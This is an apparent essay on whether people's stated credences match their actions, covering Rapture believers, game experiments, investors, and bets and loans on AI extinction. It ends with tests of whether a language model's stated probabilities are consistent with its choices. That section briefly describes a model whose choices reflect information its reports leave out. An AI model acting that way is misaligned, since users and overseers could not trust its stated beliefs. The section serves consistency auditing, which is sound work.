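Let c be a follower's credence that the Rapture will come on 21 May, and V the smallest later payment she would wait for. If she is otherwise as patient as the median Adventist, $7 in four weeks is worth $5 to her now, provided that the world is still there. With a chance of 1 – c that it will be, she is indifferent when

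(1 – c) × V = 7

| Credence in the Rapture on 21 May | Smallest payment worth waiting for |
|---|---|
| 0% | $7 |
| 50% | $14 |
| 80% | $35 |
| 90% | $70 |
| 98.6% | $500 |

Someone who turned down $500 therefore had a credence of at least 98.6%. By the same formula, the follower who would wait for $200 had a credence of 96.5%. Nearly all the followers said on the questionnaire that they were certain. Religioscope's report on a conference talk about the experiment gives the figure as 100%, but the working paper gives it only as "the vast majority".

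Augenblick and his co-authors avoided the problem of state-dependent utility, because both sides agreed that money would be worth nothing after the Rapture. (People have since used payments before and after a date to bet on AI.) They also assumed that if the world carried on, money would be as useful to the followers as to anyone else. If anything, it would have been more useful to them, since several participants said they were making financial decisions with the date in mind, and newspapers reported that believers were emptying their bank accounts. Someone who had spent her savings would badly need $500 if the world was still there on 22 May, so turning it down suggests an even higher credence in the Rapture.

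### Other reasons to refuse the later cheque

A follower whose credence was really 50% should have been willing to wait for $14. To refuse $500, she would have had to be about 36 times as reluctant to wait for a cheque as the median Adventist. Distrust of the strangers at the table could explain some of that reluctance. But even if she thought she had only a one in ten chance of getting the money, while the Adventists felt sure of it, her refusal would still imply a credence of at least 86%.

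A dislike of gambling doesn't explain the result either, since both groups opposed gambling. The researchers first kept the balls in a bingo cage, but switched to a bag after some people objected. The Adventists then circled amounts much as people do in laboratory studies of patience. Some participants needed help to understand the task, and *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* notes that economists usually assess such methods by assuming that people respond optimally to the incentives. But nobody in either group circled $5 or less, which would have been a sign of confusion.

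Self-selection is more of a worry. About half of those approached declined after reading the consent form. Some said that taking part was too much like gambling, or was work they shouldn't do on the Sabbath, and the researchers reasonably took these to be the stricter believers. But people who went to hear Camping in person two weeks before the predicted end of the world were probably more committed than most of his radio audience. The sample was also small. If 22 out of 23 people in a random sample refuse, about a fifth of the group they came from might still have accepted. The result is therefore strong evidence about the people who took part, but weaker evidence about Camping's followers in general.

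The stakes were low too. Someone who circled every amount above $5 could expect $79 if the researchers drew a ball, so refusing cost her $74 on average. But they drew a ball only half the time in the one-coin group and 6% of the time in the four-coin group, so the expected losses were about $37 and $4.60. Followers in the two groups made similar choices. The researchers would have liked to know whether anyone would pass up $5,000 or $5 million, but research ethics rules barred sums that might be coercive.

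The low stakes matter because the choice may itself have been an act of faith. The researchers explained the followers' certainty with a model based on Pascal's wager, in which people can choose what to believe. Full belief earns them heaven if the Rapture comes, but leads to bad financial decisions if it doesn't. In this model, only the belief earns the reward, so what a person does with the balls can't affect her salvation. But a follower might have thought that circling $500 would show God, or herself, that she had doubts. If so, she could have given up a sum as small as $37 to keep a clear conscience, even with a credence well below 98.6%. The choices were private, which makes it unlikely that she was trying to impress other followers but doesn't answer this objection.

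The researchers varied the number of coins partly to see whether believers would give up their belief as it became more expensive. None did, but the sample was small and may have included too few people who were close to giving it up. *The Price of Faith* (Montero, Yang and Yentzen, 2026) found an effect of cost on a much larger scale. The Adventist church forbids its members to grow tobacco, coffee or tea, and its membership grew more slowly in parts of sub-Saharan Africa where these crops would pay better. But this is evidence about who joins a church, and people can believe a church's doctrines without joining it.

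*The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016), the published version, keeps the main conclusion that the followers' beliefs were extreme, sincere and unresponsive to price. The evidence for sincerity seems good to me only when combined with the followers' behaviour elsewhere, which is hard to explain as an act of faith during the experiment. In the days before 21 May, they said goodbye to one another on their online message board. Two hours after the Rapture should have begun, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay suggesting that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the moderator had forgotten daylight saving time.

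The working paper also claims to have ruled out beliefs based on evidence. This doesn't follow, because the experiment measured how confident people were but could not show how they became confident. A follower who found Camping's arithmetic convincing, or who trusted him as an expert on the Bible, would have made the same choices as one who had decided to believe in order to be saved.

### Why the method suits extreme claims

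A credence of 50% would have been much harder to detect. The cutoff for someone with that credence is $14, compared with $7 for someone who doesn't believe in the date at all. The Adventists' average cutoff was about $20, well above their median, because some were much less willing to wait than others. An individual cutoff of $14 could therefore easily come from an impatient sceptic.

On average, the Adventists gave about a 40% chance that Judgment Day would come in their lifetime, yet they accepted a cheque dated four weeks ahead on quite ordinary terms. This does not show that they disbelieved what they said, because their choices fit a credence of 40% as well as a credence of zero. If someone with 40 years to live spreads a 40% chance evenly over those years, the chance for any particular four weeks is about 0.1%, which would raise a $7 cutoff by less than a cent.

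### Predicting an opponent's move

The best evidence on credences nearer the middle of the range comes from laboratory games. A player says how likely her opponent is to make each move, then chooses her own move with money at stake. The experimenter knows the payoffs, so he can work out which move would earn her the most if her stated probabilities were right. Economists call this move the best response to her beliefs.

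In the main experiment of Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, 28 students played a game 60 times, each against the same opponent. Both players chose Green or Red. One of them earned these points, worth five cents each:

| | Opponent plays Green | Opponent plays Red |
|---|---|---|
| She plays Green | 6 | 3 |
| She plays Red | 3 | 5 |

If she gives her opponent a probability p of playing Green, she expects 6p + 3(1 – p) points from Green and 3p + 5(1 – p) from Red. Green is better whenever p is above 40%.

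Before each move, the students wrote down their probabilities, and Nyarko and Schotter paid them for accuracy with a scoring rule. If a student had given probability r to the move her opponent then made, she received

10 cents × (1 – (1 – r)²)

A student who believes that Green is 70% likely can expect to earn 7.9 cents if she reports 70%, 7.5 cents if she reports 50%, and 7 cents if she reports 100%. This is a proper scoring rule because honesty pays best on average, but here it earns her less than a cent more than either alternative. A cautious student might prefer to report 50% because that guarantees her 7.5 cents, though Nyarko and Schotter saw little sign of this. Later experimenters have often paid in lottery tickets for a fixed prize instead, so that a player's attitude to risk does not affect which report is best for her.

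The students made the best response to their stated beliefs in 1,272 of 1,680 choices, or about 76%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Nyarko and Schotter also tested two simpler theories, that players expect the opponent to repeat the last move or to follow the average of all previous moves, and each fitted only about 55% of the choices. The students' stated beliefs therefore predicted their choices better than either theory, even though averaging past moves would have earned them slightly more in the prediction task.

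Other researchers have found less agreement between stated beliefs and choices. In Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008), people played 14 games with three possible moves for each player and failed to make the best response to their own beliefs almost half the time. Rey-Biel's *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (2009) reports best responses in 67.2% of cases, using ten games of the same size. Wolff and Folli's *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (2024) lists seven earlier studies, with rates from 52% to 89%, and reports a rate of about 68% in a new experiment.

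These percentages are not directly comparable, because a player with two moves will pick the best response by luck more often than a player with four. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that people follow their stated beliefs in some share s of their choices and choose at random in the rest. With n moves, the share of best responses is s + (1 – s)/n, which we can solve for s.

| Experiment | Moves | Best responses | By luck alone | s |
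|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 76% | 50% | 51% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52–59% | 33% | 28–39% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 33% | 51% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% | 57% |

In the second row, the higher figure comes from players who stated their beliefs before choosing. After the correction, Nyarko and Schotter's students look no more consistent than Rey-Biel's players, although their raw score is nine points higher. People probably don't choose at random when they depart from their beliefs, so the last column is only useful for comparing experiments. Still, by this measure, none of these groups followed its stated beliefs in much more than half of its choices.

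### Why the rates differ

Some mismatches between stated beliefs and choices cost almost nothing. In Nyarko and Schotter's game, a student who thinks Green is 45% likely loses about a cent by playing Red, while one who thinks Green is 90% likely loses 12 or 13 cents. A tired or bored student will make the one-cent mistake more readily, and we would learn little about her beliefs from it.

The difficulty of the game also matters. Nyarko and Schotter's students faced the same small table 60 times, whereas the players in the 2008 experiment faced 14 different ones. But Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker don't think carelessness is the whole explanation. Even after allowing for random errors in their statistical model, they rejected the hypothesis that players' moves and statements came from the same beliefs. The stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than the moves did. For instance, a player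 might choose the best move against someone who picks at random, but predict, when asked, that her opponent will be cleverer than that. Being asked for a probability seems to have made players think about their opponents in a way that choosing a move did not.

Rey-Biel's games may have been easier to think through. Each had exactly one pair of moves from which neither player could gain by switching alone, and players chose their move from that pair 70.2% of the time. Wolff and Folli list his players as making the best response to their stated beliefs in 69% of the games where one player's gain was the other's loss and 65% of the rest, which is only a small difference.

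*Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games* (Wang, 2015) compares players' stated beliefs with their moves in a game where two players take turns to end the game or pass. In the usual version, the pot grows with every pass. Players maximized their own earnings, given their stated beliefs, less often in this version than in one where the total stayed the same. One explanation is that some of them wanted the pot to grow even if the other player got more of it. If so, they acted sensibly on their stated beliefs, and their moves would seem mismatched only to an observer who assumed that they cared only about their own money.

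Asking people for their beliefs can also change their behaviour. In *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) had people play a repeated matching game, some with questions about their beliefs and some without. The questions changed the behaviour of players whose possible payoffs were very unequal. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects of asking. Where there is an effect, experiments may make people look more consistent than they would be if nobody had asked. Rutström and Wilcox also found that beliefs inferred from the opponent's past moves could predict play better than stated beliefs, the opposite of what Nyarko and Schotter had found.

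High agreement between stated beliefs and choices can mislead too, as a referee suggested to Nyarko and Schotter. A student might choose Green for a reason other than her beliefs, then report a belief that justifies it. Her report would match her choice perfectly even though the belief hadn't guided it. Similarly, a forecaster might have taken an AI safety job because she liked the people, and now give a probability that makes the decision look wise.

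### Beliefs that won't hold still

Wolff and Folli explain much of the inconsistency by supposing that people don't have one fixed probability in mind. Their example is a bet with a colleague on a football match. Your team has had the better season, but one of its top scorers is injured. During the conversation you think your team has a 60% chance of winning, so you take the bet. On the way home you remember the injury and lower the chance to 33%. Over the next few days you keep changing your mind, though you have learned nothing new. If the bet had been on a fair coin, you would have said 50% every time.

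In one model, a person has a range of possible probabilities in mind. Whenever she needs a probability, she draws one from this range and treats it as the true one. If the range is wide, the probability she acts on may be quite different from the one she reports a minute later, even though both are sincere.

Wolff and Folli expected people with more information to act more consistently with their stated beliefs. To test this, they had 55 people choose one of four boxes in 24 rounds. A participant won €7 if she avoided the box that a randomly selected person had picked in an earlier experiment, so her best response was the box she thought that person least likely to have picked. Before choosing, she saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier choices. People with more information were no more consistent. After seeing this result, Wolff and Folli came up with a model in which information makes a person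 more certain if it agrees with what she already thought, but less certain, at least at first, if it contradicts her earlier view. In their data, the two effects cancelled out.

The explanation was devised after the results, so the researchers ran two more experiments to test it. In one, they asked people for their probabilities, then asked again seven seconds later without showing them anything new. People often gave different answers, and the model predicted when they would. In the other, the researchers asked people how certain they were of their beliefs, and found further evidence that less certain people were less consistent. The relationship held when the researchers allowed for how much each mistake would cost.

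We can apply this to the woman who says 50% and declines a $10,000 course that would be worth buying at any credence above one third. Suppose the probabilities that come to her mind are spread evenly from 20% to 80%. Her average is 50%, but 22% of the time she will think of a number below one third and decline. If the course were worth buying only above 45%, she would decline 42% of the time, and if it were worth buying above 10%, she would never decline. Her refusal is therefore weak evidence against her stated credence when the threshold is just below 50%, and stronger when it is far below.

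Someone whose credence wavers around 50% in this way should sometimes act more boldly than her forecast warrants and sometimes more cautiously. Such wavering can't easily explain why a forecaster who says 50% would plan as if the probability were 5% every time she reviews her finances. Explaining that requires a cause that always shifts her choices in the same direction, such as what she wants or a habit of leaving her pension alone.

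### Investors who expect more and buy little more

In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021), Giglio, Maggiori, Stroebel and Utkus repeatedly surveyed clients of the investment company Vanguard about the returns they expected from shares, and compared the answers with what the same people held in their accounts. Investors who expected higher returns held only slightly more in shares. An extra percentage point of expected return over the next year was associated with about 0.7 percentage points more of the portfolio in shares.

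A standard textbook rule implies a much larger response. An investor who can trade freely should put the following share of her money into stocks:

share in stocks = expected extra return / (γ × σ²)

The expected extra return is how much more she expects stocks to earn than a safe asset, γ measures how much she dislikes risk, and σ is the volatility of stocks. With ordinary values of 4 for γ and 20% for σ, she should hold 31% in stocks if she expects an extra return of 5% and 37.5% if she expects 6%. Under the rule, her share in stocks rises by about 6 percentage points. The corresponding difference among Vanguard's clients was 0.7 points, roughly a ninth as much.

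Few of these investors probably had a reason to pretend to Vanguard that they expected high returns. Many weren't paying attention. The link between beliefs and holdings was stronger among people who traded often, checked their accounts more or felt more confident in their forecasts. A change in an investor's expectations did little to predict whether she would trade, but if she did trade, she tended to move in the direction of her new beliefs. Some of the gap may also come from the survey, since people who answer a question about returns hastily will appear to ignore their own beliefs.

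A forecaster who keeps putting off a review of her pension is behaving much as these investors did.

### Paying people to say what they think

In all these experiments, researchers checked whether a choice matched a statement. They can also pay people for correct answers and see whether their statements change. Political scientists have done this because Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. Some respondents may know the answer but prefer to give one that makes their party look good.

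In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber offered some respondents small payments for correct answers. This shrank the gap between the answers of the two parties' supporters by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%, which suggests that many people who had given a partisan answer had no firm belief either way. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior* (2021), Peterson and Iyengar also paid for correct answers but found that much of the gap remained. They concluded that many partisans sincerely believe different things.

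Besides removing the temptation to cheer for one's party, a payment may make people think harder or guess which answer the researchers will count as correct. If so, the change in answers overstates how many people had been stating beliefs they didn't hold. A partisan who distrusts official statistics, for example, might give the official figure for a dollar without believing it. A partisan who has come to believe a flattering falsehood will keep repeating it whatever the payment, so any remaining gap between the parties' answers can't show that anyone's belief is reasonable.

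### How often sincere people fail the test

The players in the games had little reason to lie about their beliefs, since they earned more by being accurate, but they acted against those beliefs in about a quarter to a half of their choices. Some of their statements were surely careless, so the rate may be lower for people who have thought hard about a forecast. Investors had even less reason to lie, but their portfolios responded to their beliefs only about a ninth as strongly as the textbook rule requires. This much inconsistency in a forecaster would be quite normal even if the forecaster were sincere.

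Camping's followers acted far more consistently with their stated beliefs than the players in the games did, and the professor who says 99% is more like the followers. At a credence that high, the right choice about a distant payment is obvious, and uncertainty about the exact number shouldn't change it. If he keeps putting unmatched money into an account that he can't open for decades, his only excuse would be that he has not looked at it, as many of Vanguard's clients had not. A critic could test that excuse by asking him to decide now whether to keep contributing.

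The forecaster who says 50% should be judged by the looser standard, particularly when her best choice depends on whether her credence is 50% or 40%. The partisan surveys are a separate reason for caution about what she says. They measure how much people's answers change when they are paid for accuracy, and by that measure a large share of unpaid answers on a divisive subject can be expressions of support for a side. How much weight to give each of these rates depends on which setting her decision most resembles.

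## Bets, loans and trades on AI timelines

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks people should back their forecasts by betting with someone who disagrees. In a 2016 Econlib post, he wrote that he used to think people who bet were fools, but now thinks people who don't are knaves. A reader replied that someone can be confident in a belief and still hate the thought of losing money. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a better reason to refuse an ordinary bet. If she stakes $100 at even odds on extinction by 2030, she loses $100 if she is wrong and can't collect if she is right, so she should turn the bet down even if she is 99% sure.

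Caplan avoids this problem by having the sceptic pay first. The believer can spend the money straight away, and she repays a larger sum if people are still alive after the agreed date. Like Camping's followers, she is comparing money before a date with money after it.

### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

Caplan (2017) announced a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Caplan paid him $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth by then. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. He said he would have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

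The economist Scott Sumner commented that, apart from the publicity, this was really just a loan. Its real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is about 5.5%:

100 × (1 + r)¹³ = 200

Caplan similarly described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky's help.

What Yudkowsky's acceptance implies about his credence depends on how much interest he would have paid on an ordinary loan. Suppose he would have paid no more than 2% above inflation. Then $200 in 2030 is equivalent to about $155 in 2017. If c is his credence that the world will have ended, and he cares only about the money, he should accept when

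(1 – c) × 155 < 100

so c must be above about 35%. But if he would have been willing to borrow at 5.5% anyway, $200 in 2030 is equivalent to only $100 in 2017, and he could accept with a credence of zero.

He also had a reason to bet that had little to do with the money. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, while Caplan had won every bet he had made. He joked that he could exploit both records by getting Caplan to bet on the world's survival, and he warned readers that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view about the odds. If the world survives, the bet will cost him $71 more in 2030 than a loan at 2% would have. Plenty of people would pay that for a joke and some publicity for their cause, so the bet is poor evidence that his credence was above 35%.

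### Later bets on the end of the world

Caplan says nobody else tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colbourn accepted it in 2026. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reports that he paid Colbourn $250 and that Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030.

Colbourn had made a much larger bet in 2024 with a donor who had come to favour animal welfare charities over work on AI risk. The donor sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, he must pay €20,000 plus inflation to the donor or a charity the donor chooses.

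| Bet | Length | Real interest rate | Lowest credence at which to accept, for someone who would pay up to 2% on an ordinary loan | For someone who would pay up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 years | 5.5% | 35% | 0% |
| Colbourn and the donor, 2024 | 3.7 years | 21% | 46% | 29% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | Under 4 years | At least 19% | 46% | About 30% |

Someone who would pay 10% on an ordinary loan could accept the 2017 terms even if their credence were zero, because 5.5% is cheaper. The other percentages assume that the believer has no cheaper loan available. If a bank would have lent to Yudkowsky at 2%, he should have borrowed from the bank whatever his credence, since he would not have to repay either loan if the world ended.

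Colbourn's bet in 2024 has this problem. He gave slightly less than even odds of human extinction by the start of 2028, which fits the 46% in the table. But he could have borrowed against his cryptocurrency at about 10% instead, and would then have owed roughly €14,200 rather than €20,000 plus inflation. He answered that the rate might rise and that he could lose his collateral if prices fell, and said his main motive was to show how serious he was. The bet is good evidence that he was very worried about AI, because few people would risk €20,000 to publicise a danger they thought remote. But it doesn't show whether his credence was 50% or 25%.

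A sceptic who read Caplan's 2017 announcement reported giving Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000 plus inflation if someone builds a superintelligent AI that does not share human values and the world survives. This earlier bet is about how dangerous such an AI would be, and it has no deadline.

### Bets on growth and exams

If the event would leave people alive and money in use, neither side has to pay in advance. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms of one such bet, agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous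 peak, a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count as persons, even if official statistics later include AI systems.

At odds of four to one, MacAskill's side needs a credence above 20% if a dollar is worth the same to them whether they win or lose. If growth that fast would make a dollar worth half as much, the threshold rises to 33%. The same discount would make a loss matter less to Moll and Ho, who could sensibly accept the bet with any credence below 33%. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so their value to him depends on how much good $40,000 could still do by then.

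Declining this bet is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe in a short timeline. A forecaster who gives 50% to transformative AI by the end of 2030 might expect regulation and slow construction to hold growth below 15% until 2034. She might also assign some of her 50% to scenarios that end in extinction, in which she could not collect.

Caplan has made other bets on AI that do not involve the end of the world. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes one that pays Karnofsky $5,000 if AI has drastically affected the world by the end of 2044, with Caplan himself judging whether the conditions plausibly hold. *AI Bet!* describes another, with Matthew Barnett, on how an AI will do on six of Caplan's economics exams by January 2029. An AI passing an exam does not change what a dollar is worth, so the odds Barnett accepts are easier to interpret. But a person can expect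 AI to pass economics exams and still think transformative AI is decades away.

### Reasons to refuse

A prepaid bet on extinction is a poor test of most short timelines. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction by 2030 if AI arrives by then. Her overall credence in extinction by 2030 is 10%, so she should refuse all the terms in the table unless she would pay nearly as much for an ordinary loan. If she expects to lose her salary to AI, a debt due in 2030 is even less attractive.

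The professor who gave a 99% chance of extinction within about ten years has fewer excuses. If he would otherwise borrow at up to 2% a year, he should be willing to promise about $12,200 in ten years for every $100 today. A sceptic who could earn 5% a year in shares needs only about $163 back, so any repayment between those two amounts should suit both.

The sceptic has to worry about getting paid. After Colbourn's 2024 bet, several people offered to bet against him, some for six-figure sums, and he was willing to go up to $250,000. He said the difficulty was guaranteeing that he would pay. He could have put the money aside, but a believer who locks up $20,000 to receive $10,000 has less to spend before the end than if she had not bet. A house is better security because she can keep living in it. But Colbourn had heard that a private contract secured on his house would probably not be enforceable,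 and banks had refused him a mortgage because his income was irregular.

Suppose a sceptic solves this by working through a regulated lender. The professor receives $10,000 now and owes $100,000 in ten years, secured on his house. At his 99% credence, his expected repayment is $1,000. He can't object that the gain is too small or that he has no access to credit. Nor can he object that the two sides might disagree about who won, since even Yudkowsky's terms settle that by whether people are still around. He might reasonably fear for his reputation in a public bet on extinction, since being wrong would embarrass him and nobody would be left to give him credit for being right, but the bet can be private.

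He could still refuse because he would not risk his family's home even at 1%, or because he disapproves of gambling. A smaller loan would deal with the first reason. His bank might also offer him a cheaper loan, in which case a critic should ask whether he has taken it.

Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. How heavily depends on their credence. Take someone who will earn the same income for 30 years unless the world ends in four. Suppose she can borrow freely without interest, and that her utility grows with the logarithm of her spending:

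| Credence in extinction in four years' time | Spending until then, compared with income | Debt after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% more | About 5 months' income |
| 50% | 76% more | About 3 years' income |

At 10%, she could come close to this by saving less, and Caplan would probably not notice. At 50%, he would have a point, although few lenders would lend her three years' income without security. She might also prefer to spend the money on preventing extinction, as Colbourn did.

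### Why interest rates might rise

Believers who can bet through financial markets don't need to find someone like Caplan to bet against. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked why people who are so sure about AI don't trade on it. According to the blog Strange Loop Canon, they usually answer either that they did, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, or that nobody can trade on something so unforeseeable. Owning Nvidia shares is only weak evidence that someone holds such views, because people who expect AI to be merely profitable buy them too.

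In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed interest rates as a better guide. If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save now. If they expect to be dead, they have no reason to save at all. In both cases they lend less and want to borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates. The standard formula is

r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, including for the chance of dying, g is the growth rate, and σ is how strongly they prefer steady spending to a mixture of lean and rich years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

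Chow and his co-authors then allowed for uncertainty about when transformative AI would arrive and whether it would kill everyone. Their model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% if there is no chance of transformative AI. A 50% chance within ten years adds 6.5 percentage points, and a 50% chance within five years adds 13. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that investors either did not expect transformative AI soon or had mispriced bonds on an enormous scale.

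Someone who believes the second can profit in two ways. She can short long-term government bonds, betting that their prices will fall, as they do when interest rates rise. If rates rise by three points, a fund whose bonds have a duration of 20 years loses about 60% of its value. Or she can borrow at today's rates. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will die next year, and can borrow $10 at no interest, she expects to repay only $5. Chow and his co-authors urge anyone whose short timeline is a true belief, "not merely a belief in a belief", to consider such trades. They note that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written that he was or had been short 30-year government bonds.

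### Trades that pay too late

Shorting bonds pays only if other people change their minds in time. Suppose an asset will pay $100 the day after transformative AI arrives, when money will be worthless. Whoever holds it at the end gets nothing of value, so nobody should buy it the day before, or the day before that. The short seller likewise needs interest rates to rise while she can still use her profit. For that to happen, millions of ordinary savers would have to start saving less, because the world's savings are too large for a few well-informed investors to raise rates by spending more themselves.

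Chow and his co-authors accept that the trade fails if AI kills everyone overnight before investors react. They argue that anyone who refuses to trade for this reason must expect a very sudden takeover and doubt that markets are good at absorbing information. But the forecaster could also refuse because she expects savers to push rates down. They may lend more if they fear for their wages, as some people who save more because of AI do.

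Even economists who expect AI to have enormous effects disagree about whether it would raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. If growth brought a cure for ageing, for example, people might save to buy it. Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* found that competition for wealth before AI arrives would raise interest rates substantially. A year later he built a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe assets drops to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Someone who expects transformative AI and has read both of Maresca's papers could reasonably decline to bet on rates moving in either direction.

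### What bond prices have done

Historical evidence gives some support to the interest-rate argument. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts for 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates. But that growth was a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether the pattern would hold at 30%.

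In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested how bonds react to news about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. On the simple version of the argument, a release that makes transformative AI look closer should raise long-term yields, the interest rates on long-term bonds. Yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier.

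Andrews and Farboodi's conclusion that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously seems too strong. They reach it because something about these releases seems to move the price of government debt. In their basic model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth in consumption or think an extreme outcome less likely. The model also can't distinguish between the two extreme outcomes, extinction and limitless abundance. As Andrews and Farboodi explained in an earlier version of the paper, both affect bond prices identically, because an extra dollar is worthless in either case. Other explanations fit the same fall in yields. AI might enrich people who own shares while those who rely on safe bonds expect to consume less. Good news about AI might also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

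Over a longer period, rates have risen. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. A fund with a duration of 20 years would have lost roughly 23% of its price if its yield had risen as much as the 30-year real rate since the end of 2022, so short sellers may have done well. But Halperin thought the rise since the pandemic probably came from monetary policy and the fight against inflation, with some extra pressure from companies borrowing to build data centres. He said rates were still far below what he would expect if investors shared the AI timelines common in San Francisco, though a rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect from interest rates.

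### Whether failing to trade counts against a believer

Whether a forecaster should short bonds depends on when she expects interest rates to rise, not only on her credence in transformative AI by 2030. Suppose the trade gains 60% if rates rise by three points while money is still useful, and loses 15% otherwise. To expect a profit, she needs a credence above 20% that rates will rise that much in time. She could give 50% to transformative AI by 2030 but only 10% to that rise in rates, in which case she should not make the trade. Her failure to trade would count against her only if she had also said that investors would soon recognize what was coming and drive rates higher. Even then, she might believe what she said and still not trade, since Vanguard's clients rarely traded on what they expected.

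Borrowing is a better test because it doesn't depend on anyone else changing their mind, but it works only for someone who expects repayment to be unnecessary or easy. Someone who expects abundance by 2032 has a good reason to take a cheap fixed-rate loan if she can get one, while someone who expects to be unemployed then has a good reason to pay off her mortgage.

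## Testing consistency when the agent's preferences are unknown

Nearly every test so far requires an assumption about what the person wants. Turning down a cheque is evidence about her credence only if she would otherwise like the money, and taking a loan is evidence only if we know what interest she would have paid anyway. We have even less evidence about what an AI system wants. A language model will state a probability or recommend an action when asked, but Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that nobody can pay it for a good forecast, and that it might not care about money.

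In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for a test that would work whatever the agent wanted. They asked a model how likely a patient was to have a disease and then, in a separate conversation, what it would do about the same patient. After doing this for many patients, they checked whether any roughly rational agent could have held the reported probabilities and made those choices.

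### Agents who mostly choose what is best

A roughly rational agent, in their sense, sets some value on each action when the patient is ill and some value on it when the patient is healthy. It leans towards the action with the highest expected utility but doesn't always take it. Formally, it sets the probability qₐ of taking each action a so as to maximize

Σ qₐ × EUₐ – C(q)

where EUₐ is the expected utility of action a, and C is a cost that stops the agent from always taking the best action. With one common choice of C, the agent picks almost at random when two actions are about equally good and nearly always picks the better one when they are far apart. Other choices of C describe agents who are reluctant to depart from a default, or who have tastes that an observer can't see.

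This covers a great many agents, with the restriction that the only fact about the patient that may affect an action's value is whether the patient is ill. Without that restriction, we could explain any choices by saying that the agent likes doing exactly what it did to each patient.

### Sufficiency

If the reported probability is what the agent believes, it should contain everything the agent knows about whether the patient is ill. Once we know the report, the agent's choice should tell us nothing more. This condition is sufficiency. In symbols, with a for the action, θ for the patient's true condition and p for the reported probability, it is

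a ⊥ θ | p

which means that a and θ are independent among patients with the same p.

Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 60% chance of being ill and recommends treating half of them. Of the 100 it would treat, 75 are ill, and of the other 100, 45 are ill. In total 120 of the 200 are ill, so the 60% figure is accurate for the whole group. But the model has picked out the sicker patients, which means its choices reflect information that its reports left out. If it had only the 60% to go on, about 60% of any group it chose to treat would be ill. A strong aversion to missing illnesses would make it treat more patients, but it wouldn't help it choose the right ones, and neither would carelessness or a dislike of risk.

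A model can fail this test without hiding anything. One that rounds 57% and 63% to 60% would fail slightly. A preference can also look like knowledge. Suppose a model treats old people more readily because it thinks mistakes are worse at their age. If old people are also ill more often, its choices will predict illness better than its reports do. Yamin and colleagues count such a preference as part of the model's belief, because an observer can't distinguish it from a belief about who is ill.

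### Monotonicity

The other condition, monotonicity, requires choices to shift in one consistent direction as the reported probability rises. In the simple case of two actions, a model that treats 30% of the patients it rates at 20%, and 70% of those it rates at 50%, should treat at least 70% of those it rates at 80%. If it treats only 30% of them, no preferences could explain all three treatment rates.

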